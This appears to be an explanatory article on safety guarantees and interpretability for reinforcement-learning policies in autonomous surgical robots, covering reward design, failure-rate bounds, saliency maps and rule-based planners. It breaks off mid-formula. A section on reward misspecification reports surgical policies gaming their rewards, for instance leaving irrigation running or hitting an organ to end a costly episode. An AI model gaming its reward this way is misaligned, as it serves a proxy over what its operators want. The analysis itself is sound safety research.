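# Safety guarantees and interpretability in deep reinforcement learning for autonomous robotic surgery

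## How a learned policy controls a surgical robot

In robotic surgery, motor-driven arms hold and move the instruments. In hospitals today, a surgeon almost always steers those arms directly from a console, while software does minor jobs such as filtering out tremor. In autonomous robotic surgery, software controls some of the movements itself. Many research groups now use deep reinforcement learning (DRL) for this. They let a neural network control a simulated instrument, score its progress, and adjust the network over many attempts until it can do the task. The trained network is called a policy, a function that turns what the robot observes into its next movement.

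The method raises problems of interpretability and safety. The network consists of at least thousands of numerical weights, which nobody can read as a set of rules, so a surgeon watching the robot cannot easily tell why it moves as it does. A policy can also do well in every test and still pick a harmful movement in an untested situation.

### One control step

Tissue retraction means grasping tissue and holding it aside to uncover what lies beneath. Surgeons do it repeatedly in keyhole operations, either by switching to a third robotic arm or with an assistant's help. Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, trained a policy for one form of it, in which the robot lifts the fat covering a kidney to expose a tumour before part of the kidney is removed. They worked entirely in simulation, with a model of one arm of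 the da Vinci robot and a patch of deformable fat.

Each control step starts with eight numbers: whether the gripper is open or closed, three coordinates for the instrument tip, three for the current target, and the distance between tip and target. While the gripper is open, the target is a point close to the tumour. Once the gripper has closed on the fat, the target is where the fat should go. From these numbers, the network computes a score for each available movement. The options are to move half a millimetre forward or backward along a spatial axis, or to stay still. The software follows no preset path and, apart from some deliberate randomness, takes the movement with the highest score. The arm moves, the simulated fat deforms, and the new positions become the next observation. If the tip starts 20 mm from its target along one axis, the approach takes at least forty steps.

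None of the eight numbers describes the fat, so the policy lifts a soft object without receiving its shape or tension. It takes the tumour's position from scans made before the operation. The state is the whole situation, including the tissue, and the observation is the part that reaches the network, but Pore and colleagues, like many others, use "state" for both. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics* (2023) points out that a policy with such inputs depends on whatever system measures the positions and performs poorly when the patient moves. Camera images are the main alternative. With images, designers don't have to choose which quantities to measure, but the systematic review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, August 2026) points out that images require larger networks and make the policy sensitive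 to changes in how the scene looks.

The designers give each step a numerical reward that rises as the distance to the target shrinks. With d for the distance and k for a scaling factor, the reward is −(k·d + 0.5) before the grasp and −k·d after it, so it ranges from −1 to −0.5 during the approach and from −0.5 to 0 during the lift. (The published formula prints the 0.5 with the opposite sign, which does not fit the ranges given beside it.) The designers subtract a further 1 if the arm touches an organ or the tip leaves a permitted region. The reward has no other terms, so it does not measure how much of the tumour becomes visible, which is the purpose of the manoeuvre. A policy that grasped the fat near its attachment could reach the target with the tumour still covered.

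An episode is one complete attempt at the task, in this case from a random starting position of the tip. Training searches for the policy π with the largest expected cumulative reward:

max over π of E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

The terms r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps of an episode. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. E is the average over everything that varies between episodes, such as the starting position and the randomness in the policy's choices.

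To increase the reward, Pore and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. PPO runs a batch of steps with the current network, estimates whether each movement led to more or less reward than expected, and changes the weights to make the better movements more probable. A clipping rule, which they set at 0.2, removes the benefit of changing a movement's probability by more than about a fifth in one round. Learning the complete task took roughly 800 rounds of 2,000 steps, or 1.6 million half-millimetre movements. Nobody could carry out that many movements, most of them clumsy, on living tissue, so training happens in simulators.

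The half-millimetre steps are unusual. Shahid and colleagues found that most surgical policies output continuous positions or velocities. A reward that changes at every step, like this one, is standard. A reward given only on completion leaves less room for unwanted shortcuts, but in a long task the network may never reach completion by chance, which leaves it no success to learn from.

### Why soft tissue led researchers to learning

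Robots have milled bone automatically for years without a learned policy. Bone keeps its shape between the scan and the cut, so software can turn a plan into a sequence of positions for the robot to follow. Soft tissues such as fat, bowel and liver, however, give way under the instrument, slide over the tissue around them and spring back, and their thickness and stiffness vary between patients.

Early work on automatic retraction used programmed motion. In 2010 Patil and Alterovitz used probabilistic road-maps, which search for a good path among randomly sampled configurations. Nagy and colleagues later combined camera images with hidden Markov models and fuzzy logic, and Attanasio and colleagues planned a trajectory from coordinates extracted by a vision model. Pore and colleagues object that all of these rely on engineer-designed motion sequences, which make complicated, non-linear behaviour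 hard to produce. Model predictive control is more flexible, since it computes each movement from an explicit model of how the tissue will respond. But someone has to supply that model, and Shahid and colleagues report that the approach has difficulty handling the many variables and non-linear deformation of soft tissue.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to try movements and observe their outcomes, so the controller does not have to contain equations for the tissue. Designers can also vary stiffness, friction and lighting between episodes, a technique called domain randomisation, so that the policy trains on many versions of the anatomy.

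A learned policy still depends on a model of the tissue, which is now in the simulator, so Shahid and colleagues exaggerate when they conclude at one point that learning avoids modelling it. By their own account, most simulators treat anatomy as uniform elastic material, and the fast methods that make millions of trials practical cannot reproduce stiffness that depends on direction or on blood flow. The policy therefore learns to handle the simulator's fat. In the few studies that measured success both in simulation and on physical hardware, the success rate on hardware was between 0 and 50 percentage points lower.

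### Reward or demonstration

A policy can also be learned by copying surgeons. In imitation learning, researchers record pairs of observations and expert movements, then adjust the network to make the expert's movements as probable as possible under the policy. Training uses no reward and, in the basic version, no trial and error, so it is fast. It can also use real recordings, so it does not need a simulator. However, the training data covers only situations the experts encountered. If a surgeon never lets the fat slip, the recordings contain no example of what to do when it slips. Shahid and colleagues describe imitation policies as brittle outside their data.

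A policy trained by reinforcement learning makes mistakes during training and can learn to recover from them, but it may learn the wrong behavior if the reward doesn't measure what the surgeon wants.

Many systems learn from both demonstrations and reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics* describes a retraction policy that combines human demonstrations with PPO through generative adversarial imitation learning. A separate network learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrators', and the policy earns reward for behaviour that this network cannot tell apart from theirs. Other systems use demonstrations only to steer exploration towards promising movements, and learn the policy from the reward.

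The distinction between imitation learning and reinforcement learning matters because readers often credit one method with the other's results. The best-known recent example is SRT-H, an imitation learning system that clipped and cut the duct and artery of the gallbladder on pig organs outside the body. Shahid and colleagues warn against classifying it as reinforcement learning, but they cite it in their chapter on clinical translation as a sign that hierarchical reinforcement learning is ready for the next stage of testing. The distinction matters less for safety and interpretability, since both methods produce a neural network that maps observations to movements and contains no readable rules.

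### Proof, estimate and explanation

People who ask whether such a network is safe may be asking any of three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

A proof covers every case in a stated range. For the retraction policy, it might show that whenever the gripper is open and the tip is within a certain distance of the spine, the network scores "move towards the spine" below some other movement. The proof would hold for all of these infinitely many positions, including those never tested. However, it would apply only to the network's output, so the instrument may still hit bone if the tracking system misplaces the tip by 3 mm.

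A statistical estimate comes from running the policy many times and counting failures. It covers the whole system, including tissue and sensors, and does not require examining the inside of the network. A thousand episodes without a collision are good evidence that collisions are rare in similar episodes, but they do not show what happens in the rare case or in a patient unlike those in the trials.

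An explanation gives the reason for a movement in terms a surgeon can check, for instance that the instrument went left because the fat is loose there. It can help the surgeon decide whether to intervene, but it does not limit how often the policy goes wrong. An explanation can also sound sensible without matching what the network computed.

The literature does not always distinguish the share of inputs for which a network breaks a rule from the probability that it will break one. Pore and colleagues describe their verification tool as giving "the probability of unsafe configurations", but it computes the share within a range of inputs. That share would be a probability only if every input in the range were equally likely to occur, and their own simulations show that some occur far more often than others.

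### Levels of autonomy and the clinical position

How much this matters to patients now depends on how much control surgical robots have in practice. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched nearly 38,000 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They sorted the robots by how surgeon and machine divide the work.

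| Level | Who does what | Robots (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Surgery without a robot | outside the count |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement directly and continuously | 42 (86%) |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot carries out a preprogrammed action that the surgeon has selected and specified | 4 (8%) |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for the patient; the surgeon picks or revises one; the robot executes it | 3 (6%) |
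| 4, high-level autonomy | The robot selects the plan and can finish without help; the surgeon approves and supervises | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot plans and operates without needing approval | 0 |

The da Vinci is at Level 1. The three robots at Level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, repeats the 6% figure but wrongly gives suturing and tissue manipulation as examples of what these machines do. A high level also does not imply a learned policy. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features in their FDA submissions, and those features helped with camera control, measurement and matching the robot to the patient's anatomy.

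Other authors number the levels differently. Nagy and Haidegger (2022) explain in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* that the scales derive from an international standard based on who generates, selects, executes and monitors each option. Pescio, Marzola and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, put most commercial systems at Level 0 because they reserve that level for robots that do nothing on their own, whereas Lee and colleagues reserve it for operations without a robot. *Surgery 4.0* puts automatic bone milling at Level 4, one level higher than in the table. The 86% figure applies only to the scale of Lee and colleagues.

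Shahid and colleagues repeat that figure. They found no case in which a reinforcement-learning policy had operated autonomously in a living human. They also state that fewer than 3% of applied studies use explicit safety methods, such as hard constraints in training, mathematical limits on commanded motion and formal verification.

The 3% deserves little weight. It is the authors' own estimate, not a count, and it conflicts with one of their tables, which puts safe and constrained reinforcement learning at 5–10% of the field. The sample size is also uncertain, because they report 220 included studies but elsewhere give 220 as the total number of references, including regulatory documents and background reading. Their breakdown by test setting, which puts 65–70% of studies in simulation only and 3–5% in live animals, is also a rough estimate. It seems fair to conclude that safety methods are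 uncommon, but nobody has measured how uncommon.

The finding about humans is more reliable, since a first operation of that kind would be hard to miss, and Pescio and colleagues also treat first-in-human studies as still to come. The finding's cutoff date is unclear, however, because the abstract gives March 2026 as the end of the search, while the methods section gives May 2025, with a few later papers added by hand.

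News reports up to early December 2026 show no change. In July, two humanoid robots operated on pigs, a first according to ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026). But surgeons controlled them remotely (Curl, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*), so they are Level 1 robots despite their unfamiliar form. In September, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) described hospitals in which surgeons still control the operation.

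The FDA issued draft guidance for surgical robots on 28 September (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). On 2 December it opened a two-day public workshop on how to weigh the benefits and risks of robots that act autonomously or under remote control (FDA, 2026, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*).

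## Why good test results do not guarantee safety

Developers usually judge a surgical policy by its average reward or its success rate over a set of trials. A policy can do well on both and still injure a patient. Training maximises average reward, which can be high even if the policy occasionally fails disastrously, and the reward only approximates what the surgeon wants. Training also does not determine how the network behaves on inputs that were absent from its training data. Even a flawless series of trials provides little information about rare failures.

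### Training maximises an average

Suppose a policy earns 10 points for completing an operation and loses 100 for perforating an organ. One policy completes 95% of its operations and never perforates anything, so it averages 9.5 points. Another completes 97% but perforates an organ once in 1,000 operations. The extra completions add 0.2 points and the perforations subtract 0.1, for an average of 9.6. Training therefore favours the more dangerous policy.

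A penalty above 200 points would reverse the order. But a policy that gained the same two percentage points and perforated once in 10,000 operations could still score higher, because enough reward for successful operations can outweigh any finite penalty. Very large penalties also cause other problems. According to *LapGym* (2023), which presents twelve simulated surgical tasks for reinforcement learning, penalties can hinder a policy's exploration, especially where right and wrong actions look alike, as in cutting along a line.

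Some published reward functions penalize contact with tissue far less than they reward finishing the task. Ou and Tavakoli (2024), in *Learning Autonomous Surgical Irrigation and Suction with the da Vinci Research Kit*, trained one policy to rinse clotted blood with liquid and another to suck the liquid away. The rinsing policy earns 5 points for completion and loses 0.001 for each step in contact with the tissue. Even if it touched the tissue throughout the longest permitted episode, 1,000 steps, it would lose at most 1 point. Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, trained policies to steer a camera capsule through a simulated colon. Reaching the end earned 10 points, and the penalty for touching the wall was 0.01. These rewards discourage contact slightly but don't forbid it. They don't show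 that the policies press hard on tissue, and brief contact may do no harm.

Training data also contain few examples of rare accidents. Pore and colleagues updated their retraction policy after every 2,000 steps, which is fifty episodes if each takes forty steps. An accident that happens once in 1,000 episodes would appear in about one batch in twenty, and the other updates would be based on data that did not include it.

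A network can become less safe during training while still succeeding at its task. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, trained a small wheeled robot to reach targets without a map. They measured its success rate and also estimated the share of a range of inputs for which the network obeyed safety rules, such as turning right when obstacles are close in front and on the left. That share fell late in training, when the robot already seemed to have mastered the task, as the network learned shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles.

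Instead of penalizing accidents in the reward, designers can set a separate limit on them, but this limit usually applies to an average too. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that both approaches achieve safety "in expectation only".

### The reward is only a stand-in

Reward misspecification means that the reward measures something other than what the designers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy exploits this difference to collect reward without doing the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a catalogue of dozens of real cases and gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task.

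In surgery, Ou and Tavakoli's reward for rinsing counts the blood particles that the liquid reaches. They report that without further terms, a policy easily learns to leave the liquid running all the time. They added small rewards for rinsing near the blood and stopping elsewhere, and penalties for the reverse. They also decided against training a single policy for the whole procedure, because a reward for removing contaminants would have favoured suction alone, even though rinsing first makes a clot less sticky and less likely to stick inside the instrument.

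One *LapGym* task is to pass a loop of thread over a tube and tighten it at a marked ring. The reward includes a term for the overlap between loop and mark, which guides the policy to the right place. If the designers set this term too high, the policy keeps maximising the overlap and doesn't finish the task, because finishing ends the episode and no more reward can be collected. With the discount factor used there, 0.995, one point per step collected indefinitely is worth 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200 points. To make finishing worthwhile, a completion bonus has to exceed that amount, or a somewhat smaller one if the episode has a time limit.

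Penalties can also encourage unsafe behavior. In Pore and colleagues' retraction task, a policy loses at least 0.5 points at every step of the approach, or at least 20 points over forty steps before discounting. If touching an organ ended the episode with a one-point penalty, the policy would score better by hitting the nearest organ quickly. The *LapGym* developers suspected a similar effect when their early experiments, which ended an episode at any safety violation, were more likely to fail. In all but one of their tasks, only success now ends an episode early.

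Tests reveal reward hacking only if they measure something other than the reward. An observer will notice liquid that never stops flowing, but a simulated success rate is often just another proxy for the real goal. For example, *LapGym* counts a precision cut as complete once the scissors have cut 85% of the marked line. Separate scores for safety and success can also mislead, because a policy that ends every episode immediately has a perfect safety record. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a trial as failed if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety limit.

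### Inputs that training never covered

Training adjusts the network's weights only in response to situations that came up during training. The same weights also produce an output for every other possible input, and training never rewards or penalizes those outputs directly. The colonoscopy policies receive sixteen numbers, the brightness of each square in a four-by-four grid over the camera image. Even if each square had only ten brightness levels, there would be 10¹⁶ possible inputs, and ten million training steps would cover at most a billionth of them. Most of these inputs would never occur in a colon, but nobody knows exactly which ones do.

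Networks usually give similar scores to similar inputs, which is why a policy can cope with new situations. But its choice can still change abruptly when two actions have close scores. If "left" scores 4.01 and "right" scores 4.00, a tiny change in the input can reverse their order. In one of the colonoscopy policies, changing a single brightness value by 0.18 turned a safe choice into a potentially dangerous one.

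Corsi and colleagues searched mathematically for such inputs in 300 policies trained with ordinary PPO. In every policy, they found a case where the top of the image was very bright, a sign that the wall was close, and the policy still steered upwards. They suggest that such images were rare in training. Yet ordinary PPO had reached the end of all four simulated colons with a 100% success rate. Some of the inputs may be unrealistic, but when the researchers marked where one policy broke the rules along a simulated colon, many of the violations were at sharp bends, which every colonoscopy has to pass.

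A high score may also reflect a narrow test. In the cutting task of *LapGym*, policies reached about 95% success when the cutting line was the same in every episode, but a policy can do this by memorising one movement. When the line varied, policies trained with the same algorithm reached 50% success using images and 60% using measured positions.

### What a clean run of trials shows

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

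p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The imitation-learning system SRT-H succeeded in all eight of its attempts on pig gallbladders, a record consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%. The true rate may be far lower, but a system that failed one time in five would still have a 17% chance of achieving the same record.

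Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, these trials require 500 hours of robot time, and each one needs fresh tissue. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4,700, according to the more general Clopper–Pearson bound that GS and colleagues use.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not help predict the next, and that they all come from the same range of conditions. GS and colleagues meet this requirement in simulation by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for each episode and resetting everything else. This is harder with real tissue. A laboratory that makes 3,000 attempts on ten organs has tested the policy on only ten anatomies, and ten trials without a failure give a bound of 26%.

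Three thousand simulated episodes are easy to run, but the bound computed from them applies to the simulator, not to a patient. GS and colleagues test a wider range of conditions by adding noise to the observations and movements and computing a separate bound for each noise level. These bounds cover only the kinds of disturbance included in the simulation.

*Physical AI* (2026), which also gives the 14% figure for twenty trials, adds the condition that the protocol be fixed. Choosing a policy by its test results breaks that condition. Corsi and colleagues trained 5,000 colonoscopy policies and kept the best 300, judged by success over 100 consecutive trials and by how seldom they hit the colon wall. If all 5,000 had a true failure rate of 1%, about 1,800 would complete 100 trials in a row without failure by luck. A policy chosen this way therefore needs new trials, and Corsi and colleagues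 then tested theirs in other simulated colons.

A robot that is reliable at each step can also still fail often over a whole operation. According to *Physical AI*, a sequence of fifty independent steps, each with a 98% success rate, succeeds only about 36% of the time.

### One training run among many

Test results apply to one trained network, and the same method can produce networks that perform very differently. The random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, determines a network's initial weights and the random movements tried during training. Shahid and colleagues cite work by Henderson and colleagues showing that changing only the seed can produce statistically distinct performance.

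Shahid and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of the surgical studies in their review gave statistics over several random seeds. They describe this figure as their own observation, which nobody outside the review has validated. They also find that negative results seldom appear in print. So when a paper reports a single training run, readers can't tell whether it was typical or the best of several.

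Policies trained in the same way can differ considerably depending on their random initialisation. *LapGym* trained every policy with eight random seeds. On a task in which the policy cuts a flap of tissue free, image-based policies averaged about 60% success, with a large variance between runs. The colonoscopy study found the same problem with safety. Among the 300 best policies trained with a limit on wall contact, only three obeyed all four steering rules that the researchers checked, and none of the 300 best trained without the limit did. Within each group, the policies differed only in their random initialisation, and their success in the trials did not indicate which ones would break the rules.

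A hospital would use one fixed network, and variation between random training seeds doesn't make that network less reliable. But if the manufacturer retrains it, for instance to suit a new camera, the result is a different network, and the old trials don't count as evidence of its reliability.

### The comparison with surgeons

Defenders of learned policies can reply that surgeons also start work on limited evidence, since no trainee has to complete 3,000 operations without a failure to get a licence.

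Outcomes alone can provide as little evidence about an individual surgeon as about a robot's policy. *Current system unlikely to pick up surgeons with above average patient death* (BMJ, 2016) reports that surgeons who operated on the gullet averaged 23 such procedures over two years. With so few cases, there was less than a 20% chance of detecting a surgeon whose patients died at four times the national rate of 2.4%. An 80% chance of detecting a 90-day death rate twice the national average would require data from 300 procedures by the same surgeon.

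Outcomes are only part of the evidence used to judge a surgeon. Trainees operate for years beside someone who can stop them, and examiners can ask about cases a trainee has never met, such as what to do if a vessel starts to bleed. Experience with other surgeons also makes it reasonable to infer a good deal from a few operations. That inference is much less reasonable for a network, which may reverse its choice because of a change in brightness that would not matter to a surgeon. A surgeon who does not recognise the anatomy can also pause and call a colleague, whereas a basic policy returns a movement for every input.

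A fault in a network would recur on every robot that runs it, so it could affect more patients than one surgeon's bad habit. But results from robots that share software can also be pooled. A hundred robots running the same fixed network would reach 3,000 operations after thirty each. A gullet surgeon doing 23 procedures every two years would need about 260 years. The comparison is therefore a reasonable argument for treating a policy like a trainee, with a surgeon ready to take over while results accumulate.

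## What can and cannot be explained about a policy's decisions

A supervising surgeon can ask a trainee why they moved an instrument to the left and check the answer against the anatomy. Engineers can inspect every number that went into a neural network's decision, which nobody can do with a trainee, but this helps them explain the decision much less than one might expect.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

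A small network for the fat-lifting task, with eight inputs, two layers of 64 units and seven outputs, one for each available movement, contains 5,191 adjustable numbers. Each unit in the two layers multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero. An engineer can redo this arithmetic and confirm that "left" scored 3.2 and "right" 2.9, but this restates the decision without explaining it.

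For a given input, some units output zero and the others only add and multiply, so the score for "left" simplifies to a constant plus the eight input values, each multiplied by a factor. This formula might show that "left" would score 0.3 higher if one coordinate of the tip were 1 mm larger. It is exact, but it holds only for nearby positions, because elsewhere a different set of units outputs zero. The network doesn't receive the state of the fat, so "the fat is loose on that side" can't be the reason for the movement, even if a surgeon would have gone left because of it.

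Complete access to a mechanism has not been enough to explain it in other fields either. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) recounts how Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor whose design is fully known to engineers. Even with unlimited data, the methods produced patterns that looked meaningful but did not recover how the chip is organised.

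Some researchers leave the network as it is and explain its output afterwards. Others build the controller so that readable parts choose the movement. If deleting an explanation would not change how the robot moves, the explanation was made after the fact. It may still be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what determined the movement, but someone has to check that it does.

### Saliency maps

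A saliency map is a heat map over the camera image that marks the regions with the most influence on the network's output. Producing one requires the trained network and an image. The simplest method computes the gradient ∂S/∂x, where S is the score of the chosen movement and x is a pixel's brightness. It then colours each pixel by how strongly a small change in its brightness would alter the score. Another method blurs one patch of the image at a time and records how much the scores change.

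A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the policy's decision, but the viewer has to guess why. If the map highlights a blood vessel as the instrument approaches, the policy may be avoiding the vessel or steering towards it as a landmark.

Some saliency maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested common methods on image classifiers in two ways: replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and training networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. A useful map should change substantially in both cases. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which computes gradients at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps barely changed as the weights became random, and they looked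 much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without any training.

With two further methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, randomizing the model's weights scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which against it. But the outline of the bird in the test image stayed visible, so anyone judging by eye could have accepted the map as genuine.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that 11 deep reinforcement learning papers had drawn from saliency maps, all about policies that play Atari games. Forty of the claims were meant to explain the policy's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment.

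Atrey and colleagues then tested such explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a well-known claim is that trained policies learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel does light up on the saliency maps. But when they shifted the wall and its tunnel sideways, the highlighting on the tunnel became fainter in some positions and brighter in others. This doesn't fit the idea that the policy recognises tunnels in general.

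In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player. Atrey and colleagues altered the score display in four ways, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps. The policy's performance fell by different amounts, but the score's brightness changed over time in much the same way as before. The map gave good reason to suspect that the policy depended on the score, which has no bearing on where to move, but an experiment was needed to confirm this and show how much damage the dependence could do. A surgical policy trained on recorded video could likewise come to depend on a clock in the corner of the screen.

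Researchers have responded unevenly to these criticisms. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the random-weights test to its own new method and reports that the maps change as they should. Passing this test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, so they could still be wrong. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines saliency maps with experiments on the policy's behaviour. But *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, still presents maps that highlight the gripper and the object as qualitative evidence that its policy attends to the right things.

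Maier and colleagues argue that explanations of a trained network's decisions still cannot be checked, because nobody knows the true reasons for those decisions. They rebuilt the Atari console as differentiable software, which matched a reference emulator exactly on all 64 games they tested. Researchers can now test explanation methods on a complex system whose workings they know. However, the console runs programs that people wrote, so a method that succeeds on it may still fail on a trained network.

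### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no comparisons, such as "is the tip less than 5 mm from the target?", that ends in a movement. To extract one from a network, researchers record the movement the network outputs in each of many situations and fit a tree that reproduces those movements.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published VIPER, the best-known method for turning a trained network into a decision tree, in 2018. VIPER first fits a tree to examples of the network's decisions. This tree makes mistakes that lead to situations the network would never have reached, so VIPER lets the tree control the task, looks up what the network would have done in each new situation, adds those answers to the data and fits another tree. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong movement would lose a lot of reward. The resulting trees performed as well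 as the original networks at balancing a pole on a cart and at two versions of Pong. The researchers also proved that the tree for the simpler version of Pong never loses.

How readable a tree is depends heavily on its inputs. Suppose the retraction policy moves right whenever the target lies to the right of the tip. An ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a fixed number, so it can't compare the two positions directly. To reproduce the rule over a range of 20 mm in half-millimetre steps, it needs about eighty comparisons. If an engineer adds the difference between the positions as an input, one comparison is enough. If the inputs were camera images, each comparison would test a single pixel and mean nothing to a surgeon. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their Pong policies the positions of objects. A surgical tree would need a vision system to supply such positions,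 and that system would probably be another neural network.

The copy can also differ from the original. If a tree agrees with the network on 99% of steps and the disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree on every step of a forty-step approach is only 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. If the robot runs the network and the surgeon sees the tree, the surgeon gets a false explanation wherever the two differ. Running the tree on the robot removes this problem, but researchers then have to test the tree as the policy.

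XDQN, a related method, trains a transparent model to mimic a game-playing network. Maier and colleagues criticise it because its strongest measure of correctness is agreement with that network. A model with high agreement is a good copy, but it may also copy the network's faults, which the agreement score does not measure. An expert can at least read the transparent model to look for such faults.

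### Planners with written rules

Researchers at the University of Verona have built surgical controllers that plan their steps from rules written by people. They use answer set programming, a logic programming language in which programmers state facts, the conditions and effects of each action, and a goal. A solver then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal without breaking a rule.

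Ginesi, Meli and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery*, using a training exercise for surgeons. In the exercise, the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research version of the da Vinci robot, places coloured rings on matching pegs. In one test, rings already occupied the coloured pegs, so the solver first moved a ring to a spare grey peg, a step that nobody had programmed. Planning took about a tenth of a second in the tested scenes and 1.8 seconds in the hardest case, or 8.6 seconds when the solver also had to optimise the plan.

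The plan is readable, and the movements that carry it out are partly readable. Ginesi and colleagues learned the shape of these movements from people operating the robot by hand. In their formula, a damped spring pulls the instrument towards its goal while a learned force bends the path and fades out along the way. An engineer can therefore say where a movement should end, but the shape of its path comes from data.

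The group then moved on to tissue retraction. Meli, Tagliabue and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous tissue retraction with a biomechanically informed logic based framework*, presented a first system, FRAS, which they tested in simulation. Tagliabue, Meli and colleagues, in *Deliberation in autonomous robotic surgery*, extended it into DEFRAS and ran that on the dVRK as well. The robot has to lift a sheet of soft tissue, 12 cm square and 5 mm thick, until the camera can see at least 80% of a target underneath. The planner can have an arm reach for a point, grasp, pull up, fold the tissue aside or let go. One of its rules reads:

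`grasp(A, point, (X,Y), t) :- reachable(A, point, (X,Y), t)`

The sign ":-" means "if", so arm A may grasp the point (X,Y) at step t if it can reach that point. Another rule forbids pulling upwards once the force is excessive. If a plan fails, the planner chooses a new grasping point from 25 candidates, preferring one close to the target and far from where the tissue is attached to its surroundings. A surgeon can read the result as a list of steps with the facts behind each one.

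In most test runs, DEFRAS received deliberately wrong information about the attachments. The force limit was 0.3 newtons, twice the median force in 425 preliminary simulations.

| Test | Runs | Target at least 80% visible | Runs that exceeded the force limit | Highest estimated force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRAS, simulation | 16 | 11 | 13 | 1.2 N |
| DEFRAS, simulation | 16 | 13 | 14 | 3.3 N |
| DEFRAS, dVRK with silicone tissue | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1.2 N |

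On the silicone, an average of 94% of the target was visible to the camera. Tagliabue and colleagues compare this with 90% for a learned retraction policy, but the 90% figure comes from a separate study with a different set-up, so the difference is weak evidence about which approach is better.

The force results show how a readable plan can mislead. The rule against pulling takes effect only after the force has passed the limit, so it can't keep the force within that limit. The robot also estimates the force from a simulation running alongside the operation instead of measuring it, and the estimate depends on where the simulation places the attachments. When the camera shows the tissue deforming differently than expected, a neural network called BANet proposes new attachment points. The planner's report could still describe its reasoning correctly but be wrong about the patient's anatomy,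 for example if it chose a grasping point because it was far from every known attachment, but an unknown one lay directly beneath.

Meli and colleagues state that logic-based planning formally guarantees that the robot will satisfy the rules programmed into it. This guarantee applies to the plan, as long as the planner receives true facts. DEFRAS partly guards against false ones by comparing the simulated tissue with the camera's view. It slows down when the typical mismatch exceeds 2 mm, stops and replans above 4 mm, and hands over to a human above 6 mm.

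This readability also takes engineering work, because people have to write the actions and rules for each task. In the retraction systems, the movements are straight lines with the instrument at a fixed angle. Engineers could put a learned policy under the same planner to get more flexible movements, but the surgeon would then know why the robot was grasping without knowing why the gripper approached from the left.

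### Instructions in words

Some systems replace the written rules with a second neural network that issues instructions in ordinary language. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement in the imitation-learning system that operated on pig gallbladders. An upper network takes camera images of the scene and outputs a task or a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me" (*SRT-H* project page, 2025). A lower network uses the instruction and the camera images to produce the movement. A surgeon can understand the instructions and overrule them by speaking, but the lower network is as opaque as any other neural network.

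The words are useful as an explanation only if they cause the movement. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, make this precise for self-driving cars that write out their reasoning before they steer. Let o be what the system observes, z the words and a the action. The test looks at

p(a | o, do(z = z′)),

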